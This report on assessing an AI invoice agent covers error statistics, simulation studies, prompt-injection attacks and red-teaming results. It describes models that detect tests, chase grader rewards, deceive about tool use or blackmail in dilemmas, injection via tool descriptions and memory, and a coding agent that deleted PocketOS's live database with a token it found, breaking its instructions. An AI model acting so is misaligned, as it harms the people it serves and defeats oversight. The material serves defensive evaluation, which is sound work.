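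Requiring a longer run without errors would make the company reject too many good agents. An agent that fails on only 0.1% of invoices has a 55% chance of processing 600 without an error, so it would be rejected almost half the time. Testing more invoices and allowing a few failures works better, as in the row with 1,200. The number of invoices needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The agent can process 1,200 invoices in little more than a day, and checking that the reference answers are right will probably cost more than running the test.

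### Running the same case more than once

An agent can take different steps each time it handles the same invoice, so one success doesn't guarantee another. If the runs are independent and every case is equally difficult, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 66% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.95⁸).

An agent that always succeeds on 95% of cases and always fails on the other 5% would succeed in all eight runs on 95% of cases, not 66%. Both agents have the same average accuracy, but the consistent one is much easier to manage, because the company can find out which invoices it fails on and send those to a clerk.

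Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measure this difference by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. They average the result over all tasks. Over many runs, the agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would score about 0.81, and the one that always succeeds or always fails on a given task would score 1. A high score doesn't mean that an agent is good, since one that fails every time also scores 1.

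The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and combined consistency with other measures of reliability, such as how well an agent copes with faulty tools. Across two years of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The newest models came out after the study and may do better, but a company can't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent. It can check by running a few hundred of its own invoices through the agent several times each.

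### When trials are not independent

The rule of three fails badly if the test cases resemble each other. Suppose the 300 test invoices come from ten randomly chosen suppliers, 30 from each, and the agent either reads a supplier's layout correctly every time or never does. The company has then run only ten independent trials. Passing all ten is still compatible with the agent misreading up to 26% of suppliers' layouts. The company can lower that figure only by testing invoices from more suppliers.

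Retesting an agent until it passes can also make it look more reliable than it is. The agent that fails on 0.5% of invoices has a 22% chance of processing 300 test invoices without a failure. If the company gives it four attempts, each with new invoices, the chance that it passes at least once is 63%. A vendor can report only the best run without inventing any data, so a buyer should ask how many runs there were.

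Sampling is also a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The company will learn almost nothing from 300 ordinary invoices about its assumed 1% yearly chance of a €2 million fraud.

### What the simulation studies found

A company that replays old invoices assumes that an agent's results in simulation predict its results at work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a similar assumption at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They then compared the rates of misbehaviour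 with those in real conversations after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For the types of misbehaviour where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

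The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error of that size, a company that expected five bad invoices a day would get about 105.

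Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also had some success making simulated tools more realistic. In a test on programming work, an AI model had to pick out the real run from a pair. The model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had access to the original run, the code and records of past tool responses. OpenAI was evaluating its own method on its own models, though it did publish the 21-fold error. It changed the method after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results it was trying to predict.

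Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, simulated customers of Nubank, a digital bank, talking to its support agents. Two of the team work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator, and the rest work for Nubank. They compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served customers. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. A random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. The customer used 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones.

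Nubank's use of the simulator provides better evidence. The company screened 29 model configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations before choosing a replacement for its existing model. In simulation, the chosen model failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing one, so the developers could work on this weakness before any customer encountered it. In a later live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly.

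An earlier live trial also favoured an agent that Nubank had developed with the simulator. However, that agent handled more kinds of request than its predecessor, and nobody built a comparable one without the simulator, so it is hard to know how much the simulator contributed. The simulator also used imitations of all the tools that change records. As Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge, this left delays, lasting changes to records and side effects untested. An invoice agent can fail in these areas, so a company that makes payments also needs other tests.

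Tuan and Sanyal had an AI model write 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare, and counted how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. The scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements when the model was given a structured description of the industry's rules, and 33.1% when it worked from invented customer types. With a plain request, the scenarios covered about 41%, which was not statistically significantly different from the result with the structured description.

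They also planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the tests would catch them. The tests caught only 40% to 57%, depending on the method, and no method was clearly better. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, and one of the two authors wrote both the description of the rules and the checklist for scoring it, which could favour the structured method. Tuan's commercial interest is less likely to explain the low detection rates. The invented company could do the same by altering a test version of its agent to ignore delivery records. If the altered agent still passes, the tests are too weak.

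### Why a good score may not carry over

An AI model can often tell a test from real work. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised many of the tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution". Some models change their behaviour depending on what they believe about grading, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it.

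During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model changes to raise its score. It may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two apart.

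Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by using a forbidden tool, which they had promised a supervisor not to use. The first copy should keep its promise more often than the second if the model follows its developers, and less often if it aims to please the grader.

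The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives results for two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. At the earlier stage, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. At the late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a model like this could score well on a safety test and still behave badly where it expects no grading.

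These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they weren't the product OpenAI sold, and the tests covered mostly programming. The study still gives a company a reason to make its test invoices look like ordinary work, though it doesn't show that an invoice agent will take more care with test invoices than with real ones.

Training a model on cases like those in a test can also make its score misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic experiments with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by, for example, blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of them to about 1%.

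Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the model's score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals them. They also trained on a very different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and better results in a broader assessment. So training can carry over to new situations, but a good score on the familiar test can't show whether it has. Anthropic was studying its own models, mostly smaller ones, and its audits don't cover every situation either.

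The invented company could make a similar mistake without training a model. If someone edits the agent's instructions after each failure until the agent handles all 300 test invoices correctly, the instructions may end up full of special rules for those 300. The company should set aside some invoices that nobody uses while improving the agent, and test the agent on them once at the end.

The company could also run the agent in shadow mode for two weeks while the clerks continue to pay the invoices. That would provide 10,000 current invoices, with nothing in them to suggest a test. Someone would compare the payments the agent requested with those the clerks made and investigate any differences. The method takes two more weeks of the clerks' time and misses errors that the agent and the clerks both make. It also can't show how the agent responds after a payment goes through, because none of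 its payments do.

### Who can vouch for the tests

An outsider has to decide how far to trust a company's test results. An employee is often best able to check them, because he or she can see the invoices, the agent's instructions and every failed run. But the bank regulators' definition of effective challenge also requires independence and authority, which the employee may lack.

An outside auditor has more distance from the project but usually less access. Williams and colleagues measured how much this can reduce accuracy by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's recent private data. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They also hid the model's written reasoning from the grader, as a laboratory might hide it from an auditor. For the kinds of misbehaviour that depend on this reasoning, the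 average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Outsiders can therefore learn something useful from public data, at least about chatbots, but they will miss more than insiders would. For the invented company, they would have no public collection of invoices to use.

An auditor who sees only a summary of the results can check the arithmetic but not whether the test invoices were typical. A useful audit requires the full list of test runs (including abandoned ones), the rule for choosing cases, and permission to try new cases on the version the company will use. The auditor's independence depends on who pays. A vendor can choose an auditor who is easy to please, so a large customer may prefer to appoint its own.

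Certificates are easier for a buyer to check, but they may not cover how well an agent performs. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews with which an organisation manages its AI. A certification body checks whether the organisation has such a system and follows it. The certificate doesn't cover a model's behaviour, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A vendor whose agent fails on 20% of invoices could hold the same certificate as one whose agent fails on 0.5%, if both manage their risks as the standard requires.

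The certificate can still help a buyer, because a certified vendor is more likely to have someone responsible for investigating errors and a procedure for approving changes. The buyer should check that the certificate covers the part of the business that makes the agent. For the agent's behaviour, Tuan and Sanyal propose a different kind of certificate, with a digital signature that ties the test results to one version of one agent. Their system for blocking uncertified agents is still a design. They add that regulated businesses do not yet have testing standards for agents equivalent to those for aircraft and medical software.

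### A vendor's perfect score

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and reports that the agent processed 300 invoices without a costly error. The company runs the agent on 1,000 of its own past invoices, chosen at random, and finds 12 costly errors.

The vendor may be telling the truth, but luck is unlikely to explain its result, because an agent that fails on 1.2% of invoices has less than a 3% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. The vendor's invoices may have been easier, or its staff may have adjusted the agent until it passed. The certificate doesn't show which explanation is right. The company should rely on its own test to predict how the agent will handle its invoices. That test suggests about 12 costly errors a day, or €4,800 at the usual €400 each.

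The company then finds that nine of the 12 errors involve part-deliveries, which make up 100 of the 1,000 invoices. If it sends part-deliveries to a clerk, three errors remain among 900 invoices. Calculated as before, the upper bound is just under 0.9%, which would meet a threshold of 1%. But the company chose this exclusion after seeing where the agent had failed, and almost any agent looks better without its worst category. The company should write the new rule into the claim and test the agent again on invoices it hasn't used yet.

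## How exposure to manipulation is assessed

The invoices in the company's test came from suppliers who had no reason to trick the agent. A thief can keep rewriting a false invoice until the agent pays it, so an error rate of 1.2% on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how the agent will perform against someone trying to cause an error.

Manipulation of an AI system means deliberately shaping what it reads, remembers or learns from, so that it acts against the interests of the company that runs it. An honest error involves no such intent, as when the agent misreads €1,480 as €1,840 and overpays a supplier. Misuse comes from the system's own users, such as a clerk who tells the agent to pay a friend's firm for goods that nobody ordered. A manipulator is usually an outsider with no account on the company's systems, who gets the agent to do something that nobody at the company asked for.

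Honest errors and manipulation also produce different patterns of loss. Honest errors usually occur at a fairly steady rate, so the company can budget for them. A thief looks for the kind of invoice the agent handles worst, then sends more of that kind.

### Injection, poisoning and persuasion

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI system reads, such as a PDF, email, web page or code file, so that the system takes it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's AI system to approve it.

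Attackers can also manipulate a model through its tools, because each tool's description goes into the model's input. The blog post *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at Invariant Labs in April 2025. They built a tool that supposedly supplied a random fact each day, then changed its description after it was installed. The new description led the AI assistant to send the user's WhatsApp messages to a stranger. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval offered no protection.

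An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data. The attacker may publish text in the hope that a laboratory will train on it, and the resulting model may behave normally until a particular phrase appears. A company that trains a model on its own records faces a smaller risk of this kind, because any fraudulent payment its clerks missed becomes an example of a correct one.

Memory is easier to corrupt than training data. If an injected line leads the invoice agent to note that a supplier needs no delivery check, the software may add that note to the model's input for months. The supplier's later invoices would then contain nothing suspicious.

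A supplier can try to persuade the agent in ordinary messages, without hidden text, by claiming that a manager has already agreed, pleading urgency, or asking for a small exception and then a larger one. Unlike a clerk, the agent may not remember having refused the same request five times, unless the software has saved those refusals to its memory.

A plain lie is harder to classify. In the earlier fraud, the supplier file and the invoice showed the same false account number. The thief deceived the company without getting the agent to break any instruction, so defences against prompt injection would not have helped. A company has to consider both lies and injected instructions, because a real attack may combine them.

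### Why the weakness persists

Websites once had a similar problem with their databases. A site would put a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who typed part of a command could read or delete everything. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

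A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers can mark where the invoice begins and ends, but the marks are also text, and the model may give them too little weight. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He compares the model to a deputy with more authority than the people who send it requests, and calls it "inherently confusable". He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

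Invoices make the separation even harder because they contain legitimate requests, such as to pay within 30 days or quote a reference number. Even a model that could always tell the supplier's text from the company's would have to decide which of the supplier's requests to follow.

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Boris Cherny of Anthropic sounded more optimistic in July 2026, when he called the company's new model Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but he did not claim that the problem was solved.

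### Three questions about the invoice agent

Nobody promises to eliminate manipulation, so a company has to estimate how much to expect. It can ask who can reach the agent's inputs, how often an attempt succeeds, and what the agent could then do.

Anyone who has the accounts department's email address can reach the invoice agent. The company could use an ordinary program to pass on only invoices that come from a known supplier's address and carry the number of an open order. This would keep out most strangers, but not a dishonest supplier or a thief who controls an honest supplier's mailbox. The agent also reads delivery records and its own notes, so the company should check who can write to them.

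How often an attempt at manipulation succeeds depends on the model, the company's instructions and the attacker's skill. Only tests can measure this rate, and their results apply only to the attacks the testers tried.

David C suggests estimating the possible harm by assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. An attacker with the invoice agent's tools could make payments of up to €5,000 each, write false ledger entries to hide them, and email one supplier's bank details to another. The harm also depends on how the payment tool is designed. A tool that accepts any account number the model writes can send money straight to a thief, while one that accepts only a supplier number and looks up the account itself can't pay anyone outside the supplier file.

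Exposure is low if any one of these questions has a reassuring answer. An assistant that summarises internal meetings may be easy to fool, but outsiders can hardly reach it, and it has no tools that could do damage. The model that drafts letters reads what suppliers write, but a clerk checks its drafts before they leave the company. The invoice agent reads strangers' documents and can send money, so its exposure depends heavily on how often attacks succeed.

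### How testers measure success

In a typical test, evaluators give an agent an ordinary task, put the attacker's text where the agent will read it, and check whether the agent takes a specified harmful action. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, showed in January 2025 how much this rate depends on the attacks. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, which simulates settings including an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest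 new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks developed for the office also worked in the other settings, including the bank.

The model is now more than two years old, but the reason for the jump still applies. A fixed set of attacks contains tricks that worked on earlier models, and developers have had time to train against them. A real attacker tries something, watches what happens and changes the attack. Researchers who adapted their attacks in this way have easily beaten defences that had reported success rates of 0%, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

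An average can also hide the risks that matter most to a company. CAISI tried to make the agent do five tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates differed widely between tasks. The invented company should measure the rates for false payments and leaked bank details separately, because the two would cost it different amounts.

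### What a public competition found

Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models now have successors, and several of the researchers work for companies whose models took part.

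The rates could overstate or understate a company's risk. Contestants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a thief who emails an invoice usually has neither advantage. But contestants had only one turn to influence the agent, so the results don't cover a supplier who pressures it for weeks.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice the official attack success rate against it. The higher figure is more relevant to the invoice agent, because nobody reads its final reply on each of 1,000 invoices a day, and the money leaves the account whether or not the reply reveals the attack.

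An attack can have a high chance of working even when the average success rate is low. The 0.5% average for Opus 4.5 includes beginners' failed experiments. Good attackers still succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. When the researchers later reran attacks that had worked against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model.

One attack template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the tested attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

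The invoice agent runs on a cheap model, so a thief could use an attack that someone else had developed against a better one. But the model's price doesn't reliably show how well it resists attacks. CAISI stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that robustness did not rise uniformly with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The company should therefore ask for results on the exact model its agent uses.

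### How models from late 2026 perform

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. In tasks where the agent calls tools, as the invoice agent does, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

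These results are excellent, but they come from a fixed set of attacks. In July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Part of the rise may come from other changes in how Gray Swan ran the test.

Anthropic also reports results against stronger attackers. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had practised on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. In the browser test, professional attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. The extra safeguards include programs that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and, in the browser test, a program that can block dangerous actions.

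| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successes without extra safeguards | Successes with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
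| Web browser | 10 | 2.6% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The first two rows differ only in the attacker, and the success rate with safeguards is six times higher in the second. The attacker had many attempts and had trained on the same 40 scenarios, so Anthropic regards the test as far more demanding than real conditions. A thief who has never seen the invoice agent's instructions would probably do worse. But the attacker had not trained on Fable 5.1 itself, and an attacker that had done so might do better.

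Many of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 worked on an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic uses to answer some requests related to hacking in Fable's place. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though requests that don't trigger the safeguard may also be easier to handle. The safeguard against hacking had therefore made the service easier to manipulate. A company that tests an agent should find out whether the provider ever substitutes another model, and test that model too.

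Attacks through graphical interfaces have become much harder. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of successfully attacking Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios in a similar test. Fable 5.1 has had a successor since November, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

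### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Suppose that a false invoice has a 1% chance of fooling the agent. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n invoices succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

For 100 invoices, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The same formula gives these results for other rates:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
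|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A model that is ten times harder to fool loses its advantage if the thief can afford ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%. CAISI found the same pattern. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who keeps sending similar text, but it may understate the danger from someone who learns from each failure.

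The number of attempted attacks depends largely on how much effort each one takes, and AI can make attacks much easier to prepare. SmarterArticles reports that a developer used AI to build VoidLink, an 88,000-line framework for controlling hacked computers, in under a week.

A thief can now have a model produce 100 versions of a false invoice in minutes instead of writing each one by hand. Underhill reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that criminals are also developing tools specifically for injecting instructions into agents. SmarterArticles cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose detections of injected instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These figures count detections rather than successful attacks, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks.

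Repeated attempts also give the company a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. If the company stops accepting invoices from a sender after two suspicious ones, a thief with a 1% chance per attempt has a 2% chance of success, compared with 63% over about 100 attempts. The thief can start again from another address, but if the company accepts mail only from known suppliers, each new address has to match one.

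The first success matters more than its €5,000 cost suggests, because the thief can then reuse the text that worked. If it works half the time, the thief needs about 800 invoices to get the 400 payments that make up the €2 million fraud. At 20 invoices a day, that would take 40 working days. A weekly check that compares payments with deliveries should catch the fraud long before then, as long as it doesn't rely on the agent's own ledger entries.

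### Filtering out suspicious text

A filter inspects incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. The simplest kind searches for known phrases, but David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

A filter can instead use a second AI model. *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, describes a tradeoff in choosing that model's size. A small model may be unable to decode an instruction hidden in a puzzle, while the agent's larger model can decode and follow it. A filtering model as powerful as the agent's makes every request slower and more expensive.

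Filters can still help a great deal, but their effect is uneven. Anthropic's safeguards cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. In the same test, they cut the rate against Claude Sonnet 5 only from 40.3% to 37.5% when the model did not reason before answering.

False alarms make a filter less useful. If it wrongly stops 1% of legitimate invoices, a clerk at the invented company has ten extra invoices a day to check. At two minutes each, checking them costs €2,500 a year, as much as correcting the drafting model's letters, and is easily worth paying for. But if only 25 invoices a year contain an injection and the filter catches 20 of them, the clerk would see 125 false alarms for every real attack, and might start approving flagged invoices without reading them.

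### Training the model to resist

A provider can train a model to put the company's instructions ahead of anything in a document that looks like an instruction. This training adds no cost per invoice for the company, and it probably explains much of the difference in robustness between models. Dziemian and colleagues found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

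In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), Zorz reports research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. He also warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. A provider's claim to have trained on a million attacks would therefore mean little without a measure of how much the attacks differed.

Training can also make a model less useful, because a model that has learned to distrust documents may ignore legitimate requests in them. For example, the chair supplier may write that 36 chairs came today and four will follow, and ask the company to pay only for 36. An agent that ignores this request may pay for all 40 or reject the invoice. If the company buys access to a finished model, it can't itself adjust the balance between resisting manipulation and following legitimate requests, and a new version of the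 model may change that balance.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the money

Filters and training lower the chance that an attack sways the model. A company can also design the system so that a model under an attacker's influence can't do much. David C emphasises this approach most and favours ordinary programs that limit what the system can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion that says a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, a model that has read a stranger's email can't order a payment from the company's account, because the stranger can't.

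The rule would stop the invoice agent from doing its job if applied strictly. According to The Record, a proponent of the idea accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

A less drastic design divides the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads the invoice but has no tools, and it can output only a supplier number, an order number, a quantity and an amount, each in a fixed format. The program rejects anything else, compares the four values with the order and the delivery record, and pays the account in the supplier file. An injected instruction could make the model output a false quantity, but the program would detect the mismatch with the delivery record.

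This design protects the company even if the attacker controls the model completely, as long as the company's own records are accurate. It wouldn't stop the fraud in which a thief had already changed the supplier file. The company also has to keep the supplier's text out of the rest of the system. If someone later adds a "comments" field and passes it to another model that can send email, injected text could again manipulate the system.

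The design gives up much of the flexibility that made the company want an agent. The program can't interpret a sentence about a part-delivery, and the reading model can't write to the warehouse. If 100 of the 1,000 invoices a day involve part-deliveries, and each takes a clerk two minutes, the design costs €25,000 a year. That is slightly more than the €20,000 average annual loss the company expects from the large fraud, and the design would prevent only some versions of that fraud. A firm that could not survive a €2 million loss might still choose the design, while a large company might prefer to let the agent handle part-deliveries from long-standing suppliers and send the rest to a clerk.

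A company can combine all three approaches, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone isn't enough. The design should come first for an agent that makes payments, because its protection doesn't depend on predicting the wording of the attack.

### When the supplier really has changed the payee

Suppose the chair supplier sells its unpaid invoices to a finance company, which is a common way to get cash early. Its next invoice for €1,840 lists the finance company's account for payment. The invoice is genuine, but a thief could send one with the same wording.

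If the agent follows the request, it would presumably follow the thief's as well. If it ignores the request and pays the old account, the company may still owe the money, because in many countries a customer who has received proper notice that a supplier has sold a debt has to pay the buyer. A filter that blocks the invoice prevents both mistakes, but the finance company has to wait until somebody looks at the invoice.

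Even a model that never followed an injected instruction could not determine from the invoice alone whether the sale took place. A phone call to the supplier would settle it, as it would have in the earlier fraud. Because the account on the invoice differs from the one on file, an ordinary program can hold the payment, even if the model has requested it, until a clerk has made the call and entered the new account in the supplier file.

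## Permissions and automatic checks while an agent runs

The payment system can hold a payment the model requests to an unfamiliar account, because the agent has no permission to override the hold. An agent's permissions are what its accounts and credentials technically allow it to do, whatever its written instructions say. An instruction is only text in the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it because it misreads the situation, an outsider has manipulated it, or it gives more weight to finishing the task than to the instruction.

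Permissions are also much easier to test. The company has to run hundreds of cases just to estimate how often an agent breaks an instruction. But an employee can test a permission by logging in to a copy of the payment system with the agent's credentials and requesting €5,001. If the system rejects the request, it will reject it next time too, unless someone changes the settings. The company still needs instructions, because a payment system can't enforce a rule such as "don't agree to buy anything by email".

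### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

At PocketOS, the coding agent that deleted the firm's live database had permission to do something its instructions forbade. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The firm's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

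The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The command required a token, a long password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so they appeared to be gone too, and the newest other copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

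When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is good evidence that the rules were in the model's input, but weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards to answer his question.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reported, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

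Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had the same problem before PocketOS. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, that customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to all deletions.

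| Limit | What it would have done at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| An instruction against destructive commands | Nothing: it was in place and the agent broke it |
| A token that works only in staging | Blocked the deletion of the live database |
| A token that can only change web domains | Blocked any deletion |
| A confirmation that only a person can give | Held the deletion until someone answered |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Let PocketOS undo the deletion |

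A staging token might not have been practical, because Crane needed the token to manage the domains of the firm's services, presumably including live ones. Except for a scheme for outside apps, the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where commands can be run, such as in one project, but not which commands can be run. A token for the live environment might therefore still have let the agent delete the live database. The delay is the safer remedy because it works even if the customer chooses the wrong token. PocketOS could also have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

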